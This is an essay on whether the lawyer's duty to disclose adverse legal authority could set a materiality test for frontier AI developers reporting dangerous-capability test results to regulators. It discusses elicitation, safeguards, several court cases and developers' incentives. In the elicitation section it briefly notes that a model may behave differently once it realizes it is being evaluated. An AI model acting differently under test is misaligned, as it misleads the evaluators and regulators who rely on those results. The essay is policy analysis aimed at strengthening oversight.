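# Can the lawyer's duty to disclose adverse authority set a materiality test for AI developers' safety evidence?

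## Dangerous-capability tests, regulators and the meaning of materiality

An American lawyer who knows of binding law that goes directly against the client must tell the court about it, even when the opposing lawyer has missed it. Under a test the American Bar Association set out in 1949, lawyers must disclose a decision if a reasonable judge would consider it important or feel misled if they left it out. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also hold safety-test results that undercut what they tell the public and governments about their models. The question is whether the lawyers' test could be used to decide which of those results a developer must give to a regulator.

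### What developers test for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon. Many developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which they will add protections or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, covered twelve companies with safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine. The dangers that came up most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

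Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic defines neither threshold by a score. In September 2026 it reported mixed evidence on a model named Claude Mythos 5.1.

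The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On another automated test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about real biology. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a task in modeling and designing genetic sequences that it had also given to 57 human specialists. In one of eight runs, the model did better than the best human at predicting how unseen sequences would behave.

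The human assessors were less impressed, and they disagreed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale of zero to four. The biologists' median rating was two. But seven of nine participants in an exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease thought the task would be impossible without the model.

The cyber example comes from OpenAI, which calls its highest threshold "Critical." A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal. In a notice of August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra. By September 1, it had concluded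 that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Several tests came between the two statements. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. (The US and UK governments used the same benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).) A perfect score can mean that a model has seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

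### Why one model gives conflicting results

Much of the conflict comes from elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. Testers may train the model further on the task, improve its instructions, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists these techniques and bases the level of effort on the resources a real attacker would have. Only seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain a commitment on elicitation.

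According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers have in mind and how they sample the model's answers, as well as on the model itself. This matters most when a test finds nothing, because a failed attempt is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have succeeded under the same procedure.

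The strength of the evidence from a clean test result depends on how well testers elicit the skill. Suppose a model with a dangerous skill displays it in one attempt out of twenty, and a model without the skill never does. If testers make eight independent attempts, the dangerous model will fail all of them about two times in three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66), so a clean result is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. If better elicitation raises the success rate to one in two, the dangerous model will fail all eight only once in 256 times, and a clean result is strong evidence. To find out how well their procedure elicits the skill, testers need to try it on a reference model that definitely has the skill. Even then, as the paper points out, they will overrate the procedure if the model under test realizes it is being evaluated and behaves differently.

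The number of attempts and the computing budget also matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The tests allowed budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size and, in the main experiment, up to 999 submissions per run. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity. A fixed budget can understate newer models' capabilities more than older ones', because newer models make better use of a larger budget. In the cyber tests, the models were told whether each attempt had succeeded. That is a fair assumption for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but it would be generous in many other fields.

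Safeguards also affect test results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 performed about the same as Opus 4.8, because its filters catch cyber requests and pass them to the older model. Both results are accurate, but someone who saw only one would have a poor idea of the other.

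Safeguards can also make a capability test unreliable, because a model that refuses a task looks much like one that can't do it. Anthropic therefore had its experts test an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. It later suspected that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly than the finished model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment.

Developers save many such copies during training, and the copies differ. AISI tested two copies of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated networks from end to end, as McFadyen and colleagues note. Updating a test can also change the scores. When Anthropic updated its virology question set, Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably considers differences of this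 size meaningless, but a reader who saw only one set of scores could not have known how easily the ranking reverses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.

### From results to a safety claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement about how dangerous a model is or how well its protections work. Often the claim is that the model is "below our threshold." Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its CB-2 threshold. The automated scores alone would not have led to that conclusion, and Anthropic described the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. It gave great weight to its expert testers' observations that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, occasionally misreported the scientific literature, and gave confident estimates that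 turned out to be guesses.

This is a defensible way to reason, but an outsider cannot easily check it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 and called it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It reached the same conclusion again in November for Mythos 5.2. In one exercise with that model, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. Readers cannot tell from the published threshold whether 20 days would have been enough.

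An adverse result is a test result or observation that counts against a safety claim the developer has made or is relying on. The same result can therefore be adverse to one claim and not to another. The high virology scores are not adverse to anything Anthropic said about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic already treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic also published the run that beat the best human specialist, which is at least mildly adverse to its claim about CB-2. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports the claim OpenAI made, but would have been adverse to a claim that the model was below Critical. Results can also be adverse to claims about safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, so 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI has further layers of protection.

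Safety claims reach several audiences, and each sees a different amount of the evidence. The public gets documents such as the system cards Anthropic releases with each new model, or OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which said in plain language that Astra had reached the Critical level. Outside evaluators often work with the model before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. Regulators in California and the European Union have their own laws, and Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for them.

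Some government bodies also run their own tests on models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest simulated network. The two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

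### Why the developer knows more, and what it may prefer to leave out

A government tester with access to the finished model can repeat some of the developer's work, but cannot reconstruct earlier versions of the model, runs the team stopped partway, or tests it designed and then dropped. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that people who rely on public information can rarely tell the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Evaluators with inside access can learn more, but they usually work under individual contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

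In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had already described the same information deficit from the government's side. They compared AI with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. They proposed that developers report, among other things, the results of internal and external safety evaluations and harms that nearly happened.

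A developer has the most reason to withhold adverse results, because they lead to delays and restrictions that reassuring results do not. Once OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to limit initial access to the strongest cyber functions.

Developers do not always act on the incentive. OpenAI announced its August finding the day after reaching it. The incentive is also probably weaker for results about raw ability than for other adverse results, because a high score in finding software flaws helps to sell a model to security teams, while a failed safeguard or misbehaviour in testing does not attract customers.

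Any workable duty needs a way to pick out the results that matter, because a regulator could not simply ask for everything. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 56 times on just two of its biology tests, with eight attempts under each of seven conditions in all.

### The four parts of a disclosure duty

A law that requires people selling a used car to tell the buyer about its faults has to settle four things. The first is the trigger, the event that starts the duty, such as offering the car for sale. The second is knowledge, meaning whether the duty covers only faults the seller knows about or also those a careful owner would have found. The third is materiality, or how important a fault must be before the seller has to disclose it. A worn floor mat presumably isn't important enough. The fourth is the penalty, perhaps a refund or a fine.

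A duty on AI developers would have the same parts, and each would raise difficulties. The duty might apply when a company releases a model or when it makes a safety claim. It is hard to establish what a large company knows, because an alarming result may sit in a log that no employee has read. The parts also interact, since a heavy fine will produce little disclosure if the materiality threshold is so high that almost nothing meets it.

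Materiality can itself be subjective or objective. Suppose the car once stalled on the highway, a mechanic found nothing wrong, and the owner honestly decided that the episode was unimportant. She sells the car without mentioning it. Under a subjective test she has done nothing wrong, because only her own view of its importance counts. Under an objective test a court would ask whether a reasonable buyer would have thought it important. Most buyers probably would, so she has broken the law despite her honesty. The objective test does not, however, change what she must know to be liable. If her son was driving when the car stalled and never told her, a law that covers only known faults would not apply to her.

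The lawyers' 1949 test is objective in this sense, but it uses a reasonable judge instead of a reasonable buyer. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a reasonable regulator. If a safety team sees one alarming run out of eight, sincerely attributes it to chance and leaves it out of the file, the team has complied under a subjective test. Under an objective test, compliance depends on how a reasonable regulator would interpret one alarming run in eight, which in turn depends on how much that regulator understands about elicitation.

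## The adverse-authority rule, its test and the court cases

Rule 3.3(a)(2) of the American Bar Association's (ABA's) Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold legal authority "in the controlling jurisdiction" that the lawyer knows is "directly adverse" to the client's position, if the opposing lawyer has not disclosed it. The rule sets no threshold of importance and does not mention whether a reasonable judge would feel misled. An ethics committee introduced both ideas in 1949, while interpreting an older and vaguer text. The ABA is a private body, so its model rules and ethics opinions bind lawyers only where a state's courts adopt or follow them.

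### From Canon 22 to the present rule

The ABA's first ethics code, the Canons of 1908, called in Canon 22 for "candor and fairness" toward courts and other lawyers. The canon, as reproduced in Putney's *Candor And Fairness*, also condemned particular acts, such as knowingly citing an overruled decision or a repealed statute. Those acts misstate the law, but a lawyer could also cite only good law and leave out a contrary decision. In 1935, an ABA member asked the association's ethics committee whether lawyers had to disclose such decisions when their opponents did not know of them.

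In Opinion 146, the committee concluded that the lawyer must disclose the adverse decision. It based this on the phrase "candor and fairness" and on the lawyer's position as an officer of the court, who owes the public as much as the client and has a duty to help the court administer justice. After disclosing the decision, the lawyer could still argue that it was wrong or that the court should not follow it. Cindrich reprinted the committee's reasoning in an attachment to *Memorandum Order*, a federal ruling of November 2001.

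Opinion 146 did not define which decisions were adverse enough to require disclosure. When a member asked the committee to reconsider and clarify it, the committee issued Formal Opinion 280, dated June 18, 1949. The committee first narrowed the duty to "directly adverse" decisions. It inferred this limit from Opinion 146, which had mentioned the lawyer's right to attack an adverse decision but not the right to "distinguish" it, which means arguing that its facts differ too much for it to govern the present case. That omission was weak support for an important limit, and later lawyers could claim that any decision they were able to distinguish had never been directly adverse. But the committee refused to confine the duty to "controlling authorities," the decisions that would settle the case.

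The ABA then rewrote its code twice but changed the duty little. The Model Code of Professional Responsibility of 1969 treated the lawyer mainly as an advocate, yet it kept the duty in DR 7-106(B)(1). The Model Rules replaced the Code in the 1980s and stated the duty in nearly identical words in Rule 3.3(a)(3). That rule is now Rule 3.3(a)(2), but most of the cases below use the old number. Neither the Code nor the Rules included the test from Opinion 280.

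The committee applied the test from Opinion 280 in Informal Opinion 84-1505 of March 1984, which Mannheimer (2001) quotes at length in *Tyler v. State*. A plaintiff's lawyer had learned of a decision that could be read as adverse to the client, on the meaning of a statute that few courts had interpreted. The committee told the lawyer to disclose the decision immediately. The test is therefore still the ABA's reading of its own rule, but a state that adopts the rule does not automatically adopt that reading.

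### The Opinion 280 test

The committee expressed its test in two ways, one of which is a general formula. When a lawyer expressly relies on a legal proposition, the duty covers any decision that goes directly against it and that the judge hearing the case would reasonably consider important.

The other way is a set of three questions about a decision that the opposing lawyer has overlooked:

- Should the court clearly consider the decision in deciding the case?
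- Would a reasonable judge feel that a lawyer who argued the contrary, without mentioning the decision, had lacked candor and fairness?
- Might the judge feel misled, because the lawyer had implied that he knew of no adverse authority?

The general formula and the question about what the court should consider both concern the decision's value to the judge, and together they make up the importance question. The questions about candor and about feeling misled concern the impression the lawyer has given, and they make up the misled question. In their treatise on legal ethics, the law professors Geoffrey Hazard and William Hodes reduced the test to these two questions, joined by "or," and Mannheimer quotes their version with approval.

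The two halves of the test can give different answers. Suppose a lawyer tells a judge that no court in the state has ever rejected her argument, although she knows of one brief trial-court ruling that did. The ruling may be too slight to affect the judge's decision, so the answer to the importance question might be no, but the judge would still feel misled on discovering it. The committee thought that a lawyer could create a similar impression without such an explicit claim, because presenting a proposition as the law implies that the lawyer knows of nothing directly against it. On this view, the argument is a half-truth, a statement that is true as far as it goes but misleads by what it leaves out.

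The wording is loose in places. Asking whether the court should "clearly" consider a decision seems to set a higher standard than asking whether a judge would "reasonably" consider it important, and many omissions "might" make a judge feel misled. The committee addressed this by telling lawyers to disclose in doubtful cases. It also limited the duty to propositions on which the lawyer expressly relies, so she need not disclose adverse decisions on points she never argues. Likewise, a test result is adverse only to a particular safety claim.

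The scope of the duty also depends on how much other law is available. The committee saw no need for a lawyer to cite every relevant decision when the law is settled, but it thought the duty might be broader when the question is new and there is little authority, because a single decision is then a large share of what the judge has to work with. By the same reasoning, one alarming test run would matter more if a developer had tested for a danger only a few times.

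Whether a decision is important enough to disclose is an objective question, so the lawyer's own opinion of its weight does not settle it. But the rule also requires actual knowledge. The lawyer must "knowingly" fail to disclose, and the authority must be "known to the lawyer to be directly adverse." The combination is odd, because a lawyer breaks the rule only by knowing something that depends on what a reasonable judge would think.

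### Which authorities count

In *Persuasion through Candor*, an article for Colorado's lawyers, Glenn (2019) interprets "legal authority" broadly to include court decisions, statutes, rules and regulations, and sometimes decisions that are not yet final. The duty applies before any "tribunal," which covers courts, arbitrators whose decisions bind the parties, and government agencies when they judge a dispute. The term does not cover mediators, who help the parties settle a dispute but do not decide it.

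States disagree about what "controlling jurisdiction" means. In a state case, it usually means the state. In a federal case, it usually means the federal district or the circuit, which is a group of states under one appeals court. Most versions of the rule refer to authority *in* that jurisdiction, not authority that binds the court. As Glenn reads the cases, a lawyer must therefore disclose decisions of lower courts and courts of equal rank if they are directly on point. The Federal Bar Association's *The FBA Ethics Minute* gives the example of a decision by the federal trial court for southern Ohio. The decision does not bind the court for northern Ohio, but a lawyer there might still have to cite it because both courts belong to the same circuit.

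Other authorities read the phrase more narrowly. New York's version of the rule refers to "controlling legal authority." New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 2008 that only binding decisions count. The North Carolina State Bar's *Duty to Disclose Adverse Legal Authority* (2018) reached the same result for its members, who need not mention rulings of lower courts or courts of equal rank. It relied on a comment to the rule that describes legal argument as a discussion of the law "properly applicable" to the case. The narrow reading is easier to follow because a lawyer can work out which courts bind the judge without guessing what the judge would find important.

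Cindrich had to choose between the two readings in Smith v. Scripto-Tokai. A three-year-old had started a house fire with a butane utility lighter, and the family sued the manufacturer. The manufacturer's motion asking Cindrich to rule for it without a trial had been pending since April 2001. On September 21, another federal trial court in Pennsylvania rejected the manufacturer's position on negligent design in a very similar suit, Hittle v. Scripto-Tokai. Both suits involved the same manufacturer, manufacturer's lawyers, governing law and legal arguments. The lawyers did not tell Cindrich about the Hittle decision.

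Hittle did not bind Cindrich, because the two courts rank equally. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's ethics handbook confined the duty to decisions of higher courts, and Cindrich conceded that the lawyers might legitimately have relied on that. He nevertheless preferred the ABA's reading. Hittle was important to him because it involved the same facts, issues and law. Reading it could have saved him time, and he could have adopted the other judge's reasoning or explained why he disagreed. He also thought the lawyers would probably have told him about Hittle if they had won it. A useful practical check, then, is whether the discloser would have treated the same item as important if it had been favorable.

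Cindrich denied the manufacturer's motion and criticized the lawyers in the November order, but he did not fine them there. He had already rebuked the manufacturer's counsel in June 2000 for failing to acknowledge a federal appeals court decision that did bind him. He issued a further order in the case, *Smith v. Scripto-Tokai Corp*, on December 28, 2001. As law, the November criticism is one trial judge's preference, and it went against the guidance of Pennsylvania's own bar. It is better evidence of how judges decide importance in practice. The judge who was not told about a decision is usually also the one who decides whether a reasonable judge would have wanted to know about it. Cindrich relied on his own expectations rather than those of judges in general, writing that Opinion 280 matched "this judge's expectation of candor."

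### The defence that the case was distinguishable

Almost every lawyer who omits an adverse decision can point to some difference between it and the present case. If any reasonable difference excused the omission, lawyers would seldom have to disclose anything. Hazard and Hodes wrote that this reading "trivializes the rule."

The defense had about as good a chance in *Tyler v. State* as it could have had. Eugene Cyrus represented David Tyler, who had pleaded no contest to felony drunk driving. The offense was a felony only because Tyler had two earlier convictions within five years, and Cyrus argued on appeal that those convictions were invalid. The state asked Alaska's Court of Appeals to dismiss the appeal, arguing that even if Tyler could withdraw his earlier pleas, prosecutors could convict him again of the same two offenses and he would still be a third offender. Cyrus replied that any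 new convictions would come after the latest offense and so could not count as prior convictions.

Three years earlier, in McGhee v. State, Alaska's Supreme Court had rejected nearly the same argument from a driver who wanted his license back sooner. The state's lawyer missed the case. Cyrus knew the case well because he had been McGhee's lawyer, but he did not mention it in his reply. The judges found it themselves and dismissed Tyler's appeal because of it.

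When the court asked him to explain, Cyrus answered that McGhee did not control the outcome because it concerned an agency's power over licenses, not a criminal conviction. He had impressive support for this view, since four months before he wrote Tyler's brief, trial judge Dan Hensley had considered McGhee in another of Cyrus's cases and decided that it was distinguishable.

Mannheimer, who wrote the court's opinion, accepted most of this. He agreed that reasonable judges could differ over whether McGhee governed Tyler's appeal, and he assumed that Cyrus honestly believed it did not. But Cyrus had still broken the rule, because McGhee was the only Alaska decision the court knew of that came close to the question, and its result was the opposite of the one Cyrus wanted. A reasonable judge would have considered it important, even if they ended up distinguishing it. Cyrus was free to make his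 argument about licenses and convictions to the court, but he had to cite McGhee when he did.

The court fined Cyrus $250, out of a possible $500. The fine also covered a separate violation, in which he wrongly told the court that Tyler had gone to trial. Mannheimer acknowledged that the misunderstanding about "controlling" authority might count in Cyrus's favor, because no Alaska appellate court had interpreted the rule before.

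Cyrus asked for a rehearing, pointing out that he had cited McGhee in his opening brief. The court was not persuaded, because he had cited it on an unrelated point, before the question of reconviction came up. Merely naming an adverse case in a filing does not satisfy the duty, because the lawyer must let the judge see which argument the case counts against.

*Massey v. Prince George's County* involved a weaker defence and higher stakes. Willie Massey was asleep in a vacant building in Maryland in November 1992 when, by his account, police officers set a dog on him without warning. He sued, and the officers' lawyer asked the court to dismiss his excessive-force claims, relying mainly on a decision from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings do not bind courts in Maryland. Massey's lawyer filed a one-page response that cited only the same decision. The judge dismissed the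 claims largely because of it (Messitte, 1995).

When Messitte asked for further argument on a different point, Massey's lawyer cited Kopf v. Wing, in which the Fourth Circuit had refused to let a judge throw out a similar claim about a police dog. Fourth Circuit decisions do bind Maryland's federal courts. Prince George's County had been a defendant in Kopf, had asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and had lost in the Fourth Circuit again after a retrial. Messitte reinstated Massey's claims and ordered the county to explain why it had not cited Kopf.

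The county's lawyers listed factual differences between the two cases, but some of them helped Massey. The man in Kopf was suspected of armed robbery, while Massey was unarmed and at most a trespasser, so the police had less reason to use force on him. Messitte, in *Supplemental Opinion*, issued in March 1996, found the other differences unconvincing or immaterial. He also had an objection that would have applied even to good distinctions. A lawyer who leaves out a case because it is distinguishable is betting that the judge would have agreed, which Messitte called "a bold and risky gambit." He thought the wiser course was to cite any Fourth Circuit decision that came close to being relevant, try to distinguish it, and let the judge decide.

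Courts had rejected the defence long before these cases. Mannheimer cites Shaeffer v. State Bar, a 1945 California decision about a lawyer who had not disclosed an appellate ruling because he considered the relevant passage a non-binding side remark. California's Supreme Court told him that he should have cited the ruling and argued the point openly. In 1989 the Seventh Circuit wrote that lawyers must cite adverse cases that are "ostensibly controlling" before arguing that those cases do not apply.

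The judges' reasoning is persuasive because a lawyer loses little by disclosing an adverse case. The lawyer can still argue for distinguishing it, and loses only the chance that it will go unnoticed. A developer that blames an alarming result on a faulty test could likewise report the result and give its explanation. The reasoning is less helpful on how far the duty extends. Messitte's advice for staying out of trouble, to cite anything that comes close to being relevant, goes well beyond the rule. Mannheimer was more careful, contrasting Alaska's duty with the British one, which requires barristers to cite all relevant law, favorable or not.

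### Waiting for the opponent to find it

The rule excuses a lawyer from disclosing authority that the opponent has already disclosed. That seems to reward waiting, since a lawyer could leave a case out of her first brief and see whether the other side finds it. Glenn recommends disclosure in the first brief, although she found no decision on the matter in Colorado or its federal circuit.

She relies on the Eleventh Circuit's *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988). The owners of Porky's, a Florida lounge, wanted to stop the county from enforcing a ban on nude and semi-nude entertainment in places that served alcohol. Their lawyers, Eric Latinsky and Fred Fendt, asked a federal court for an injunction and for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can sometimes grant before hearing the other side. The lawyers described the limits on a local government's general power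 to pass such laws and cited several cases.

The lawyers left out a Florida Supreme Court decision, less than a year old, that had changed the question. It held that the state had passed its special constitutional powers over alcohol on to cities and counties. Courts had to presume that local bans under those powers were valid. Latinsky had taken part in that case. The lawyers also omitted an earlier US Supreme Court decision on the same powers.

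The county's lawyers later cited the controlling decision, but the trial court sanctioned Latinsky and Fendt anyway, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed. Its judges wrote that the pair had undertaken to describe the law to the court and had withheld the latest development "with apparently studied care." The possibility that the county would find the case did not excuse them, particularly since the judge might have granted the emergency order after hearing only their side. Rule 3.3(d) requires broader disclosure in such ex parte hearings. On appeal, the lawyers argued that the omitted decisions did not control. The judges acknowledged that lawyers may argue for their own interpretation of a precedent, but these lawyers had offered theirs only after the trial court sanctioned them.

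The court in Jorgenson acted under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers answerable for what they sign and file, so the case is not strictly about the adverse-authority rule. The court's short opinion never mentions Opinion 280, but its reasoning closely fits the misled question. Everything the lawyers cited may have been accurate, but a judge who relied on their memorandum would have applied the wrong legal standard.

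### Whether the lawyer should have to know

Lawyers violate the rule only if they know about the adverse authority. Susan Saab Fortney, a professor of legal ethics, defends this limit in the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority*. Without it, she argues, disciplinary bodies would face problems over the lawyer's state of mind and how to prove it. She adds that the duty matters only when the opposing lawyer has failed to do the research, so the rule already makes up for that lawyer's mistake.

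The limit can reward ignorance, because a lawyer who searches thoroughly and finds a damaging case must disclose it, while one who never looks has nothing to disclose. Other rules reduce this advantage. Jan Jacobowitz, who directs an ethics program at the University of Miami, told the ABA Journal that awareness of adverse authority is part of the separate duties of competence and diligence. A lawyer who does not look may therefore break those duties without breaking the duty to disclose.

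Messitte took this approach in Massey. The lawyer who had filed the county's motion claimed never to have heard of Kopf, having joined the office more than a year after the decision. The senior lawyers who knew about Kopf claimed they had taken no active part in Massey's case. On the county's account, nobody had *knowingly* withheld anything. Messitte accepted that this might well be true but asked whether the lawyer ought to have known about Kopf. He thought everyone in the office should have known about a decision in which the county had been a defendant. He told the office to collect the law on excessive force, make it available to every lawyer and supervise court filings more closely.

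He imposed no sanctions beyond publishing his criticism. The outcome shows that a test of individual knowledge suits organizations poorly. The county had litigated Kopf for years and by any ordinary standard knew about the decision, but it escaped sanctions because the people who knew about it were not the ones who signed the filing. The same could happen, without anyone planning it, at a frontier developer where one team runs a test and another writes to the regulator.

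Mannheimer also considered what exactly the lawyer has to know. He insisted that an omission does not become a violation just because the court later decides that the case was directly adverse. The lawyer must have known it at the time, but he need not have believed that the case defeated his argument. It was enough that Cyrus knew others could reasonably read McGhee as rejecting his position or casting serious doubt on it. In his first response, Cyrus did not deny knowing this and argued only that McGhee was not controlling.

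In his request for a rehearing, he argued for the first time that the definitions of "directly adverse" were so imprecise that a lawyer would rarely *know* that a case met them. A few cases would clearly qualify and a few clearly would not, he said, but the rest would lie in "a vast middle-ground." He also claimed he had thought McGhee was so different that mentioning it would not have helped the court.

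The court turned him down without settling either point. It refused to credit claims about his state of mind that appeared only in a filing signed by a colleague, and it ruled that he had raised them too late. It had already concluded that any vagueness did not matter in his case, because he had never denied seeing McGhee's relevance. The objection therefore remains open to a lawyer who raises it in time and swears to it. On Mannheimer's reasoning, a lawyer who sincerely failed to see that a case was relevant would have a defence, however unreasonable the failure. The objective half of the test covers people who recognize a problem and decide that it is unimportant, but not people who never recognize it.

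The same opinion applies a stricter standard to false statements than to failures to disclose adverse authority, which are punishable only when the lawyer has actual knowledge. Cyrus confused Tyler with other clients and wrongly told the court that Tyler had gone to trial. Mannheimer assumed that the mistake was innocent but still found a violation, because Alaska's rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before asserting a fact in a court document.

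It is hard to prove that a lawyer knew of an adverse decision. Fortney points out that if the opponent did not know about a decision, it may be difficult to show that the lawyer did. The North Carolina State Bar lets disciplinary bodies infer knowledge from the circumstances, but this helps only where the circumstances point to it. In Tyler and Jorgenson, a lawyer in the case had worked on the omitted decision. In Smith, the defence lawyers had just lost the omitted case, and in Massey, the county had been a party to it. Knowledge is easiest to prove in situations like these, but they are probably a small share of those in which lawyers know of an adverse decision. A lawyer who found the decision during research and did not mention it would leave much less evidence.

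### Breaches that go unnoticed

An omission appears in the law reports only if someone finds the missing authority and a judge chooses to write about it. We therefore can't tell from the cases how often lawyers break the rule. Cindrich observed in 2001, more than half a century after Opinion 280, that there was not much case law on this part of the rule. That could be because lawyers generally obey it or because violations generally go undetected.

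Two cases show some of what the reports miss. Cyrus did not tell Judge Hensley about McGhee either. The prosecutor in that case overlooked it, Hensley found it on his own, and his decision described it only as "not cited by either party." The omission became more widely known because Cyrus later used Hensley's ruling to defend himself in Tyler. The Federal Bar Association describes another case, without names, in which a company's lawyers failed to cite a recent appeals decision that had rejected their client's position. The case settled as soon as the judge ordered the lawyers to appear and explain the omission. Their firm paid part of the settlement, and the judge took no further action.

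The best evidence comes from Massey, because Messitte, unusually, ordered the county to search its records. The county had to list every case since the Kopf decision in which someone had sued over a police dog, and state whether its lawyers had cited Kopf. It listed 18 other cases and warned that the list might be incomplete. Its lawyers had not cited Kopf in any of them. By Messitte's count, they had asked a judge to dispose of five of the cases without a full trial, and judges had granted at least two of those requests outright. Messitte had granted one of them himself. He decided to review that ruling and to write to the judges in the other cases.

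Not all of these omissions are proven breaches. The list records only what the county filed, so the opposing lawyers may have cited Kopf themselves, and the county's lawyers may not have known about it. The list also covers only one office and one kind of lawsuit, which Messitte examined because he already suspected a problem. Still, his inquiry into one missing citation found several more, at least one of which he had previously missed himself.

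The known penalties are too mild to deter much on their own. Indiana's Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a lawyer in 2000, but Cyrus paid $250 and the county's lawyers paid nothing. Glenn gives lawyers a more selfish reason to comply: judges trust advocates who confront adverse authority openly and stop trusting those who hide it. This assumes that judges will find out. They did in both of Cyrus's cases, because McGhee was a published decision that any judge could look up.

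## How an advocate's position differs from an AI developer's

A developer's test results, by contrast, are in its own files, and a regulator who suspects that one is missing has no public source to search. Developers therefore need a disclosure duty more than lawyers do, since they can keep a result hidden permanently by not disclosing it. But the duty would be harder to enforce, because nobody outside the company is likely to find the missing result by chance.

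Even a regulator who learns of a result may not be able to interpret it. Messitte could read Kopf and judge the county's distinctions for himself. If a developer reports an alarming run and blames a faulty test, the regulator can check that explanation only with the instructions, the logs, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. A duty on developers would have to cover this material too. The Social Security Administration's *Submission of Evidence in Disability Claims* (2015) addresses a similar problem by requiring people who seek disability benefits to submit the whole of any medical record they receive, so that they cannot pick out the helpful pages.

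### Clients, licenses and control over the evidence

A lawyer who discloses an adverse decision hurts a client who trusted her. Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* shows that, under Model Rule 3.3(c), the duty applies even to information the lawyer would otherwise have to keep confidential. An AI developer has less reason than a lawyer to object on grounds of confidentiality, because it speaks for itself and has no client to betray. It does have secrets of its own, including details of dangerous capabilities that could help an attacker. Those are good reasons for a regulator to store the safety results securely, but weaker reasons to withhold them from the regulator.

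A developer is arguably in the client's position rather than the advocate's. People in a dispute do not normally have to volunteer evidence against themselves, but some laws require it. The Social Security rule applies to claimants personally as well as to their representatives, and the English duty discussed below falls on the party who asks the court for an order.

Lawyers also hold a license and a public office of sorts. *The Duty of Candor* (Bayer, 2008) quotes Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote as a New York judge in 1928 that a lawyer is, like the court, "an instrument or agency to advance the ends of justice." The ABA committee relied on this idea in its 1935 opinion. AI developers have not taken a lawyer's oath, so the committee's argument does not apply to them.

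This is a good reason not to treat developers as already bound by the lawyers' rule, but a legislature could still write a similar one. The Social Security Administration applies its rule equally to representatives who are not lawyers, and saw no basis for distinguishing the two groups. A duty that bound only lawyers would also be easy to avoid, because a developer could have an engineer sign the safety report. According to a comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.9 Advocate in Nonadjudicative Proceedings*, lawyers have no exclusive right to appear before agencies that are making rules or policy, and the professional rules may not apply to the other people who do.

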